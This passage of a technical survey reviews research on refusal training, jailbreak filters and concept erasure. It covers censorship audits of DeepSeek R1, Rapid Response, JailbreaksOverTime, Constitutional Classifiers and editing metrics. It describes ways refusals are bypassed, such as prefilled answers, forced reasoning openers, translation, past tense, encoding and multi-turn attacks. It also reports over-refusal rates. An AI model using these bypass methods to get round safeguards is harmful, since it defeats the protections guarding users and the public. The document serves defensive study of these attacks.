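Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) cast some doubt on how little the distilled models inherited. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, they searched for subjects that a model refuses by writing the first words of its answer, so that it would continue with a list of forbidden topics. They then tested each topic with ordinary requests. The distilled 70-billion-parameter model refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, protests and several other subjects sensitive in China, although it had refused 0.15% of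 the questions in *R1dacted*.

Part of the difference comes from what the two teams measured. Rager and colleagues looked for the topics most likely to produce refusals, while Naseh and colleagues averaged over a fixed set of questions. Small differences in how they ran the model may also matter. When Naseh and colleagues made the full R1 start its reasoning with a typical opening phrase, repeated if necessary, the model answered 97.86% of the questions it had refused. A setup that encourages reasoning could therefore hide most of the refusals.

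Even compressing a model can change what it refuses. Rager and colleagues examined a version of the 70-billion-parameter model that Perplexity had retrained to remove political refusals. It refused none of ten sensitive groups of topics at full precision, but refused all ten when they stored its weights in 8 bits to save memory.

### Why the Chinese rate varies so much

In a second 2025 audit, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked R1 to comment on 646 topics from the same archive of deleted articles and found far fewer refusals in Chinese. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models, including DeepSeek, 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The table compares the results with those of *R1dacted*.

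| Prompts in Chinese | What counts as a refusal | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,030 questions that R1 had refused in English | Stock answers and explicit refusals | 99.57% |
| 145 questions about Chinese politics | Short answers with typical refusal phrases | about 36% |
| 646 topics from deleted articles | Error messages and blank answers | 1.9% |
| The same 646 topics | Answers that use none of the topic's words | 11.1% |

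The 99.57% is the share of questions R1 refused in English that it also refused in Chinese, not its refusal rate for all sensitive questions in Chinese. The other two studies didn't select questions based on R1's response, so they included many that it answered.

The definitions also differ. A stock answer about Taiwan usually contains the word "Taiwan", so Qiu and colleagues wouldn't count it, but Naseh and colleagues would. The choice matters most in Chinese, because only 0.02% of the Chinese refusals in *R1dacted* were explicit. Counting only explicit refusals would have missed almost all of them.

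*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in the form of refusals by newer models from Chinese developers. The models tended to decline political requests openly in English but more often deflected them in Chinese.

The evidence for lower rates in Korean and Farsi comes from *R1dacted* alone, since neither Qiu and colleagues nor Pan and Xu tested those languages. Pan and Xu found that every model they tested in both Chinese and English refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

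### Refusal training in many languages

If refusals weaken in some languages, a developer can train on more languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tried this on several open models. They removed the harmful words from English requests, translated the remaining templates and filled the gaps with harmful words in each language. They also filled the same templates with harmless words to produce harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. These requests test over-refusal more strictly than harmless requests that only share a subject with harmful ones.

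The first experiment tested existing models with 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. Translation raised the attack success rate of Olmo-3.1-32B from 0% to 13.7%. The rate stayed below 1% for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, but GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the matching harmless requests, compared with 3.5% for Qwen. Llama-3.3-70B had a higher attack success rate in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). A model's rate in English is therefore a poor guide to its rate in other languages, which can be higher or lower.

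Neuwinger and colleagues then trained smaller models in two stages. They first fine-tuned each model on refusals, harmless answers and general instructions. They then sampled several answers from the fine-tuned model and trained it to prefer the better ones. The table shows the rates before training, after fine-tuning and after preference training.

| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
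| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% |

Fine-tuning stopped most leaks but made all three models refuse more harmless requests. Preference training reversed much of that increase without bringing the leaks back. Apertus ended up better on both measures, while Olmo still refused about seven times as many harmless requests as before. The true over-refusal rates may be lower, because human raters agreed only 65% of the time that requests labeled harmless were harmless. The training also reduced mathematical ability, with Llama's score on a test of school problems falling from 84.0% to 68.5%.

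The models also improved almost as much in languages that weren't in the training data as in those that were. A developer may therefore not need examples in every language if the training covers enough of them.

### Uneven data or poor generalization?

A model's refusals may depend on wording or language because its training data contains few examples in the past tense or in Farsi. The model may also generalize poorly, failing to apply what it learned to requests with the same meaning. These explanations overlap, since a shortage of past-tense examples would do no harm if the model generalized perfectly from the present tense. A developer needs to know which examples to add and how far their effect will spread.

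Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that past-tense requests fall outside the range of the refusal examples. They cite earlier findings that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. They suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but have to represent different tenses differently, though they didn't measure these representations. R1's results in Korean and Farsi show that refusals don't always carry over fully between languages.

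The harmless training data may also contribute. Models learn to answer many questions about history, which are similar to harmful requests in the past tense. As with "lynx" and "kitten" in the linear calculation, training that preserves answers to the history questions may also preserve answers to the harmful requests. The summaries of o1's reasoning fit this explanation, since the model identified the possible harm but answered because the question was about the past.

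Counting the refusal examples in the training data by tense and language would help most, but developers rarely publish that data. Without it, Rager and colleagues point out, an auditor can't tell whether a developer trained a particular refusal deliberately or it spread from other examples.

The past-tense repair lacks a comparison with a model trained on 394 additional refusals in the present tense. If that model also refused past-tense requests, the original problem would be too few refusals overall. If it didn't, the tense of the examples must matter. Researchers could study languages the same way, by training separate models on equal numbers of refusals in Chinese, Korean or Farsi and testing each model in all three.

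Liu and colleagues gave Chinese-developed models political requests and, separately, asked them to classify the same requests by how much each would help people organize. The models refused some requests that only expressed criticism, even though they could distinguish criticism from organizing.

Liu and colleagues also compared requests that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models refused requests about China substantially more often than requests about a foreign or fictional place. Here the refusals followed a real difference in meaning, even though the wording had barely changed.

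Both methods would work for tense. A researcher could ask a model whether a past-tense request would help someone cause harm, and then make the request itself. A model that doesn't recognize the harm needs to learn that a request can mean the same thing in either tense. A model that recognizes the harm but answers anyway needs examples showing which questions about the past to refuse, and enough harmless history questions that it keeps answering those.

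## Blocking a family of jailbreaks from a single example

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 394 examples to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests, but a developer facing a new kind of attack may have only one example of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measures how much protection that one example can provide.

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They usually combine a harmful request with a trick for getting it past the safeguards. People can reuse the trick with other requests and modify it when it stops working, so blocking only the exact prompt observed would achieve little. The block is meant to cover every prompt that uses the trick, or a close variation of it, to deliver a harmful request.

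Peng and colleagues edited only the filter in front of the model. They assumed that the developer could recognize a successful jailbreak only by reviewing the model's answers afterwards, and then had to stop similar prompts before they reached the model.

### Six families and their variants

The test covers six families of jailbreak. In general terms, the attacker does one of the following:

- has another language model rewrite the request until it works
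- hides the request inside a different task
- persuades the model to change its rules about refusing
- fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers
- leads up to the request over several messages
- puts the request into code

For each family, Peng and colleagues built three sets of attacks. The first supplied the examples that the developer observes. The second used the same trick, and the third used an unseen variant of it, such as a different code or a different kind of surrounding task. Each set drew on 100 harmful requests, and no request appeared in more than one set, so even the second set tests whether a block carries over to new requests.

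The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama Guard 2, an openly available language model trained to judge whether a prompt is safe, screened prompts before they reached each model. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. To measure over-refusal, Peng and colleagues used harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT.

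### From one example to a thousand

To get more training data, Peng and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3.1 70B, write variants of the observed jailbreak. They call this "jailbreak proliferation":

1. They show the model the observed jailbreak and name a different harmful request.
2. The model summarizes the trick, then writes a new prompt that applies it to the new request.
3. They repeat this about 1,000 times for each family, spreading the variants evenly over many harmful requests.

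Some variants came out wrong. In one, the model was supposed to write a prompt requesting instructions for a dangerous device, but wrote one asking how to make an emergency alarm from household items. The prompt still contained the trick, but the request was harmless. If enough such prompts are labeled "jailbreak", a filter may learn to block the trick regardless of the request.

Peng and colleagues then compared five defenses that use the variants, along with harmless queries from WildChat:

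- **Text patterns.** A language model writes a search pattern for each observed jailbreak and each variant. It gets up to five attempts to produce a pattern that matches the attack without matching known harmless prompts. The filter blocks any prompt that matches at least one pattern.
- **A classifier on embeddings.** A small model turns each prompt into an embedding, and a simple statistical classifier learns to separate the jailbreaks from the harmless queries. Each harmless query counts five times as much as a jailbreak.
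- **A guard shown similar examples.** For each new prompt, the system finds the five known jailbreaks or variants with the most similar embeddings and shows them to Llama Guard before it decides. Nobody retrains the guard.
- **A fine-tuned guard.** Llama Guard trains on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and variants and an equal number of harmless queries. Peng and colleagues then adjust its threshold so that it refuses as many harmless training queries as before.
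- **An added instruction.** A language model writes a short reminder of the target model's principles that stops a known jailbreak without making the model refuse a harmless prompt. The system adds the reminder that worked on the most similar known attack to the end of the user's prompt.

### How far the block reached

After fine-tuning on one example from each family, the guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks from the same families and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. The success rates fell to 0.4% and 6.4% of their original values, so the remaining share was about sixteen times as large for the unseen variants.

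Text patterns also did well within the families, cutting attack success by a factor of more than fifteen after one example. But they and the classifier on embeddings lost much more of their effect on the unseen variants than the fine-tuned guard and the guard shown similar examples did. The added instruction sometimes worked better on the unseen variants than on the original families.

A developer who tested only attacks from the observed families might have chosen text patterns, which take little compute and are easy to inspect but depend on spelling. Each pattern covers prompts that share some string of characters with a known attack, so thousands of patterns cover thousands of small regions. A pattern written for one code would match another only by chance. The embedding classifier has a related problem, since a small embedding model may place two encodings of the same message far apart.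 A language model that acts as a guard can use what it learned about both codes in training.

The variants account for much of the fine-tuned guard's success. Averaged over the same-family and unseen-variant tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time without variants and about 1.3% of the time with 1,000 variants per family. Peng and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant by repeating the observed examples when there were fewer variants, so the improvement comes from variety, not longer training.

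Other defenses gained less from more variants. Attack success roughly halved against the text patterns and the embedding classifier, and barely changed against the added instruction. With no variants, the added instruction had worked better than the patterns and the fine-tuned guard. Attack success against the fine-tuned guard was about 40% lower when the strongest language model wrote the variants than when the weakest did, though it didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger. The other defenses hardly benefited from a stronger model.

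"One example" needs some qualification because the guard was trained on one example from each family at the same time, and the families overlap. The unseen variant of the several-message attack also puts the messages into code, and the code family supplied training examples of coded text. Some of the guard's success on a variant may therefore come from training on a different family. Llama Guard could also recognize harmful requests before the experiment, so the single example adapted an existing ability. Peng and colleagues didn't test the guard on a seventh family left out of training.

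They also point out that attackers who know about the method may be able to design attacks that evade it. Because a block comes only after someone has noticed a successful attack, the approach is better suited to preventing harms that require long use of a jailbroken model than harms that a single answer could cause.

### Harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks

All five defenses increased refusals of harmless WildChat queries. Peng and colleagues plot the rates and describe the increases as acceptable. The fine-tuned guard had the smallest increase. Its threshold adjustment was meant to keep refusals constant, so one would expect a small increase if the adjustment carried over fairly well from the training queries to new ones.

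This test favors the guard, because its harmless training queries also came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that part of the result may come from the guard adapting to that collection. The collection had also been filtered for inappropriate content, which probably removed many harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

A jailbreak's nearest harmless neighbors are innocent requests in the same form, such as an ordinary message in code. In the training data, most prompts that used one of the tricks were labeled "jailbreak", while the harmless examples were ordinary queries. A guard could therefore score well on both kinds of attack by blocking the form regardless of the request. WildChat probably contains too few harmless prompts in these forms to expose this. Neuwinger and colleagues' matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests would be a better test.

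### Attacks that change over months

Peng and colleagues created the unseen variants themselves. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) instead followed jailbreaks that people shared online between February and December 2023. Its dataset has about 3,900 dated jailbreaks and 19,650 dated harmless queries.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues sampled templates according to how many votes they had or how quickly they were gaining votes. Most of the other jailbreaks come from online forums. Nearly every template got its own harmful request, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorizing requests.

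They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then compared this fixed detector with two they retrained every week, setting all three to flag 0.1% of harmless queries. The fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Retraining on human labels raised this to 99.7%, as did retraining on the detector's own labels.

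A detector can learn from its own labels only if new attacks are similar enough to old ones for it to label them correctly. Self-training worked less well when people labeled prompts from only the first week instead of the first month. With 1% of harmless queries flagged, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that Piet and colleagues never retrained. A detector retrained on human labels still caught 99.8%.

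To see what happens with an entirely new kind of attack, they tried two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG, which search for text that makes a model comply. No such attacks appear in the dataset. They also tested a second approach, "active monitoring", which looks for jailbreaks by their effect:

1. It selects prompts that led to a harmful answer.
2. It separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
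3. It puts ten other harmful requests in its place, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers include at least five kinds of harm, it concludes that the rest of the prompt is a reusable jailbreak.

The table gives the share of all jailbreak prompts that each approach detected. In the first column, both approaches flag 1% of harmless queries.

| Approach | Jailbreaks in the dataset | AutoDAN | GCG |
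|---|---|---|---|
| Detector retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 9% | 12% |
| Active monitoring | 81.5% | 40% | 59% |

The retrained detector was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of jailbreak and missed about nine out of ten unfamiliar ones. Active monitoring did worse on the familiar ones, partly because it does not flag failed attacks. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks in the dataset, 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts.

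These results suggest that the two studies' methods could be combined. Active monitoring is too slow and expensive to check every prompt before the model answers, but it could find the first example of a new jailbreak family. A developer could then generate variants and retrain the filter, as Peng and colleagues did. Piet and colleagues suggest adding newly discovered jailbreaks to the detector's training data.

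The slow change in the dataset may not be typical. Much of it consists of changes in the popularity of 76 templates, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to get around it. Attackers who did might change their methods much faster.

Some new attacks also take more retraining than others. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that learns from each new wave of attacks, and reports that the guard adapted less easily to requests in Zulu or in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard continuously against a program that keeps inventing attacks. This guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks, but that figure doesn't measure how often the guard blocks safe inputs.

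### Training on variants before an attack appears

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic also trained filters on synthetic variants, but they started from written rules instead of an observed attack. These rules, which they call a "constitution", list kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules block help with acquiring restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry.

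A language model writes requests and answers for every category. The developers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, inserting them into known jailbreaks, and having a language model write further attacks. One classifier learns to check the user's prompt. Another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Sharma and colleagues describe the allowed categories as essential for limiting over-refusal. These categories work like a list of protected inputs, except that the developer describes the inputs in general terms instead of listing each one. Sharma and colleagues chose separate classifiers partly because, in early experiments, training a model to stop giving harmful answers to successful attacks didn't reliably carry over to other settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

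To test generalization, they assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts using tricks and transformations that were not in the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these attempts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. Fewer than 5% therefore got through, close to the 6.4% of unseen variants that got past Peng and colleagues' guard, although the two tests used different attacks and models. Training on more kinds of transformation generally helped the classifiers catch more attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

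A system can resist jailbreaks and still refuse too many ordinary requests, as an earlier prototype did. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one trick that would work on nearly all harmful questions in a subject. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had submitted one that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it unusable.

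The later version, which blocked 95% of the new attacks, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. Refusals rose more for harmless chemistry questions, which are much closer to the blocked content than most conversations are.

In the most serious reports of attacks on the prototype, people had mainly either reworded the questions to sound innocent or elicited very long answers that happened to score well under the grading scheme. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. Answering a reworded question isn't a leak if the rewording removed the harmful part of its meaning.

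They expected people to find further weaknesses and named Rapid Response as one way to repair them. According to *Rapid Poison*, Anthropic has since included Rapid Response in its ASL-3 safeguards. The paper also warns that attackers can corrupt the generated training data, which could make the filter block harmless prompts or let jailbreaks through.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a newer system from Anthropic. Attackers had learned to make a prompt or an answer look harmless when a classifier saw it alone, so the researchers had one classifier read both together. To save computation, they later added a first stage that checks everything and passes only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects.

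People tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answers. Costs are relative to the first system's.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
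| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system had the fewest weaknesses per attempt, at about a quarter of the first system's rate. But the counts are so small that if the two systems were equally easy to break and each discovery were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the reward program found one for the two-stage system after considerable effort and with automated tools.

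The reduction in cost is much clearer than the improvement in robustness. Over-refusal also fell far below the 0.38 points in the 2025 study, but most of that drop had already happened in the first system in the table, which has the older design, so the new design can't be the main reason for it.

The refusal rates in the table cover general traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even when every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of general conversations. Two filters with the same overall refusal rate can therefore refuse a chemistry student's harmless questions at quite different rates.

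## How to measure a radius and how to choose one

To measure an edit's radius, its owner needs a test built around the scope they intend. Once they know how leaks and spillover change with distance, they can decide how far the edit should reach.

### Testing both sides of the edge

1. Write down the intended scope before making the edit, and decide the doubtful cases. Someone replacing cats with dogs should settle in advance whether lynxes and cartoon cats count. Otherwise it is tempting to settle them afterwards in whichever way makes the edit look better.
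2. Write test prompts at increasing distances from the edited prompt, both inside and outside the scope.
3. Keep these prompts apart from the ones used to make the edit. Hold back whole kinds of wording, such as all descriptions, as well as individual sentences.
4. Run the unedited model on the same prompts, so that the results can be corrected for the base rate.
5. Plot leaks and spillover as two separate curves against a named measure of distance.

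Pairs of prompts work well for the second step. Each row below changes the wording in one way and gives an example on each side of the edge. None of the harmless prompts mentions dogs, which could hide spillover.

| What changes | Should no longer produce a cat | Should work as before |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | I spotted a cat near a window | I spotted a fox near a window |
| Spelling | a photo of a catt | a photo of a cart |
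| Language | 猫 | 狐狸 (fox) |
| Word | kitten | lynx |
| Attributes | a small red cat | a small red fox |
| Name left out | a whiskered house pet that purrs | a wild animal with tufted ears and a short tail |
| Second object | a cat beside a blue teapot | the teapot in the same picture |

The third step can change a result considerably. Xue and colleagues collected 15 synonyms, subclasses and descriptions for each concept they erased. They trained their method, CRCE, on ten of these and held back five. Across 20 kinds of object, the edited model still produced the target in 12.8% of images for the trained terms and 26.3% for the held-back ones. Corrected for the base rate, these figures are 15% and 29%. The paper's discussion of the results quotes the 12.8%. Even the 26.3% may be too low, because one language model wrote both sets of terms and users may choose quite different words.

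When leaks are rare, mistakes by the judge can account for many of the reported ones. Suppose an automatic judge recognizes a share s of the real cats and wrongly reports a cat in a share f of the pictures without one. If it reports cats in a share m of all pictures, the true share is:

(m − f) / (s − f)

If the judge catches 95% of leaks (s) and wrongly flags 2% of clean pictures (f), a measured leak rate of 5% means a true rate of about 3.2%, and a perfect edit would still appear to leak 2% of the time. The tester can estimate s and f by labeling a sample of pictures by hand. The sample should come from the edited model, since the judge may make different errors on its pictures.

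The curves in the fifth step are more useful than an average, which depends on the mix of test prompts. An owner can reweight a curve to match the requests their own users make. Listing the worst results by name also helps, because a low average can include one synonym that nearly always leaks.

### Scores from knowledge editing

Researchers who change single facts in language models have a similar problem and have developed standard scores for it. A typical edit in this field, called knowledge editing, makes a model answer that Tim Cook works for Amazon instead of Apple. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNIEDIT*, set out three requirements:

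- **Reliability:** the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.
- **Generality:** it also gives the right new answer to related prompts.
- **Locality:** it answers unrelated prompts as it did before.

The simplest test of generality is a paraphrase score, the share of reworded prompts that get the new answer. A neighborhood score tests locality on similar facts that should stay the same. If the edit were a redaction, a low paraphrase score would mean that rewording the prompt can still reveal the redacted information, and a low neighborhood score would mean that the redaction also changed answers about similar facts.

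Both scores depend on which prompts the tester includes. Chen and colleagues list six kinds of prompt for generality, including other names for the subject, reversed questions and questions that combine the edited fact with another one. They list four for locality, including other facts about the same subject and the same kind of fact about another subject. CounterFact, a widely used test set, covers only one kind for each score.

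Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on a set of closely related facts. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, while 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. GLAME changed the largest share of the facts it should have (68.2%) and also did the least damage to the rest (54.5%). Damage tended to be greater where the facts to preserve lay close together in the model's internal representations. This is only a correlation, but it suggests testing for spillover in these crowded regions first.

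These tests usually present each prompt on its own. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when another sentence comes before the prompt. Its test set, CHED, contains 314,385 of these sentences for 21,782 facts, built around words linked to each fact in Wikidata. For example, a sentence about Tim Cook's former employer might come before a question about who develops the iPhone.

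Park and colleagues edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B. An edit counted as successful if the model's next 50 tokens included the new answer and not the old one. The table compares MEMIT, a standard editing method; EMMET, a variant of MEMIT; and CoRE, their own method, which trains each edit to have a similar effect after different contexts.

| Test | MEMIT | CoRE | EMMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact, no context | 90.9% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
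| After a word related to the old answer | 72.7% | 83.1% | 90.5% |
| After the old answer itself | 46.4% | 55.4% | 78.0% |
| After the new answer | 93.6% | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| Paraphrases | 73.2% | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| Neighboring facts (48.1% before editing) | 34.7% | 34.8% | 14.7% |

About half of MEMIT's edits fail when the prompt follows a sentence containing the old answer, and its paraphrase score doesn't reflect this. EMMET does best in this context, but it ruined the model, whose average on five tests of general ability fell from 49.9% to 7.4%.

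The strict definition of success probably exaggerates some failures. A model that has just read "Apple" may mention Apple again for other reasons, even if it also gives the new answer. Park and colleagues therefore replaced the related words with random ones and checked only the next ten tokens. When the context was part of a user's message, MEMIT succeeded 73.9% of the time after words related to the old answer and 85.2% after random words, so the related words caused part of the drop. An equivalent test for a redacted chatbot would be to make the blocked request after some conversation about the same subject.

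### What a combined score hides

Researchers often combine leaks and spillover into a single score to rank methods. In an experiment that erased ten kinds of object one at a time, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, used a harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/(100 − E) + 1/(100 − R) + 1/K)

E is the percentage of images that still show the erased object when the prompt names it, R is the same percentage when the prompt uses a paraphrase, and K is the percentage of images in which other objects remain recognizable.

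After MACE erased "bird", E was 0, R was 24 and K was 74.9, so H = 3 / (1/100 + 1/76 + 1/74.9) = 82.2. Despite this high score, nearly a quarter of the paraphrased prompts still produced birds, and recognition of other objects had fallen from 90.0% to 74.9%. An edit with the same E that leaked on 10% of paraphrases and kept recognition of other objects at 65% would get the same score, though many owners would strongly prefer one edit to the other.

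A harmonic mean penalizes a very weak component. One version of ESD leaked on 84% of the bird paraphrases and scored 35, while an ordinary average would have been 63. But a harmonic mean penalizes moderate weaknesses only slightly. MACE's ordinary average is 83.6, close to its harmonic mean. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of formula in *SELECT*. Their edit to "garbage truck" scored 91.4, even though synonyms still produced the truck in 22% of images.

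The formula also doesn't adjust for the base rate. Because the unedited model drew the other objects recognizably only 90% of the time, a perfect edit to "bird" would score 96.4. Two of the three components measure erasure, so the formula weights leaks more heavily than damage, whatever the owner's priorities are.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a tester tries n independent prompts and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

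(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Prompts without a leak | Highest plausible leak rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single leak in n prompts raises the upper limit on the true leak rate to about 4.7/n. In Zheng and colleagues' cat experiment, at most one of the 100 Chinese prompts leaked, so the true rate for such prompts could be as high as 4.7%.

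This works only if the prompts are independent. A hundred images made from ten prompts may carry much less information than images from a hundred different prompts. If all ten images for each prompt agree, the tester effectively has only ten results, and the limit is 26% instead of 3%. Zhang and colleagues generated 200 images for each term and found no cats among those for "cat". They could conclude that this word leaks less than 1.5% of the time, but they couldn't conclude the same about an untested synonym.

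Measuring spillover usually takes more prompts, because the tester has to detect a small fall in a high rate. A test with 50 images could easily miss a fall from 94% to 90%. The tester needs about 700 independent images from each model for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

A low leak rate also offers less protection when people can keep trying. With a 1% leak rate, the chance of at least one leak in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. After 100 tries it is 63%. These figures assume that every try has its own 1% chance of leaking. If one prompt in a hundred always leaks and the rest never do, repeating one random prompt 20 times still has only a 1% chance of producing a leak, while trying 20 different random prompts has about an 18% chance.

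### Average leaks and the worst leak

People who deliberately look for leaks don't choose prompts at random, so an average can badly underestimate how often they succeed. Xiong and colleagues ran several edits on 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted the body parts that a nudity detector found. In a separate test that allows a comparison, they used 380 prompts from an automated attack called Ring-A-Bell. SLD and SAFREE steer the model while it generates an image, without changing its weights.

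| Method | I2P detections, as a share of the unedited model's | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Receler | 21% | 4.2% |
| SLD | 20% | 78.7% |
| MACE | 16% | 4.0% |
| SAFREE | 11% | 55.8% |
| Semantic Surgery | 0.1% | 1.1% |

An owner who looked only at the I2P results would prefer SAFREE to MACE, but more than half of the attack prompts got past SAFREE. The numbers in the two columns aren't comparable, because one counts body parts and the other counts successful attacks.

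A random sample puts an upper limit on the average leak rate for inputs like those in the sample. A search shows only that the worst leak is at least as bad as the worst one it found, because a better search might find something worse. The owner should therefore report both results, along with how many attempts the search made and whether it had access to the model's weights.

### Weighing a leak against a wrong block

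Let p be the probability that an input is in scope, B the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless input, and L the cost of a leak. Blocking the input has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, and letting it through has an expected cost of pL. Blocking is cheaper when:

pL > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + L)

If a leak and a wrong block are equally bad, the owner should block inputs that are more likely than not to be in scope. If a leak is 50 times as bad, the owner should block any input with more than a 1/51 (about 2%) chance of being in scope. That would include "a small furry pet" even if only one in 40 people who typed it wanted a cat.

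A filter can apply this rule to each prompt. With an edit to the weights, the owner can usually control only how far the effect spreads, so the rule applies to each additional band of distance instead. Extending the edit is worthwhile as long as the share of in-scope requests in the next band exceeds B/(B + L). In the table's made-up example, an edit blocks everything up to a chosen distance and nothing beyond it. The last two columns show the total harm from stopping after each band, in units of B.

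| Band | In-scope requests | Harmless requests | In-scope share | Cost if L = 50B | Cost if L = 5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 900 | 100 | 90% | 4,100 | 500 |
| Middle | 60 | 540 | 10% | 1,640 | 740 |
| Far | 20 | 1,980 | 1% | 2,620 | 2,620 |

With L = 50B, the edit should include the middle band, because its in-scope share of 10% is above the 2% threshold. With L = 5B, the threshold is about 17%, so the edit should stop after the near band. A real edit weakens gradually, so the owner would multiply the requests in each band by the measured leak and spillover rates.

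The probability p has to reflect real traffic. Developers often train and test classifiers on equal numbers of blocked and harmless prompts, which makes a prompt seem far more likely to be in scope than it is. Suppose one request in 10,000 is in scope and L = 50B. A feature of the prompt then justifies blocking only if it is at least about 200 times as common among in-scope requests as among harmless ones (9,999 / 50 ≈ 200).

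The harm also differs from input to input. After one leak of instructions for a weapon, further leaks of the same instructions may add little harm, but each unwanted picture of a real person may harm that person again. Owners may also underestimate B, because people whose harmless requests fail will often leave without reporting the problem.

### Lists of what to erase and keep

Stopping at a fixed distance works only if the share of in-scope inputs falls steadily as distance increases. CLIP similarity doesn't behave that way, since it puts cats closer to "dog" than hounds are. To test the consequences, Xue and colleagues trained two versions of CRCE with the same loss. One sampled its training concepts from a sphere around the target in CLIP's embedding space, while the other used lists written by a language model. For terms that weren't in the training data, the sphere version still produced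 the erased object in 62.4% of images, compared with 26.3% for the list version. The sphere version kept slightly more of the neighboring objects (84.8% against 79.6%).

CRCE adds two terms to ESD's loss. The first makes the diffusion model treat each term on the erase list like the target, and the second keeps its output unchanged for each concept on the keep list. The language model rates how certain it is about each entry, from 0.2 to 1.0, and CRCE weights the entry accordingly. Each training step randomly selects five entries from the erase list and three from the keep list. When the selections were fixed instead, leaks on unseen terms rose to 32.2%.

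| Method, objects | Erased name | Listed terms | Unseen terms | Unseen neighbors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83.3% | 87.2% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| ESD | 3.3% | 37.7% | 39.9% | 69.9% |
| MACE | 2.1% | 12.1% | 9.1% | 68.8% |
| SPM | 36.0% | 31.0% | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| CRCE | 1.3% | 12.8% | 26.3% | 79.6% |

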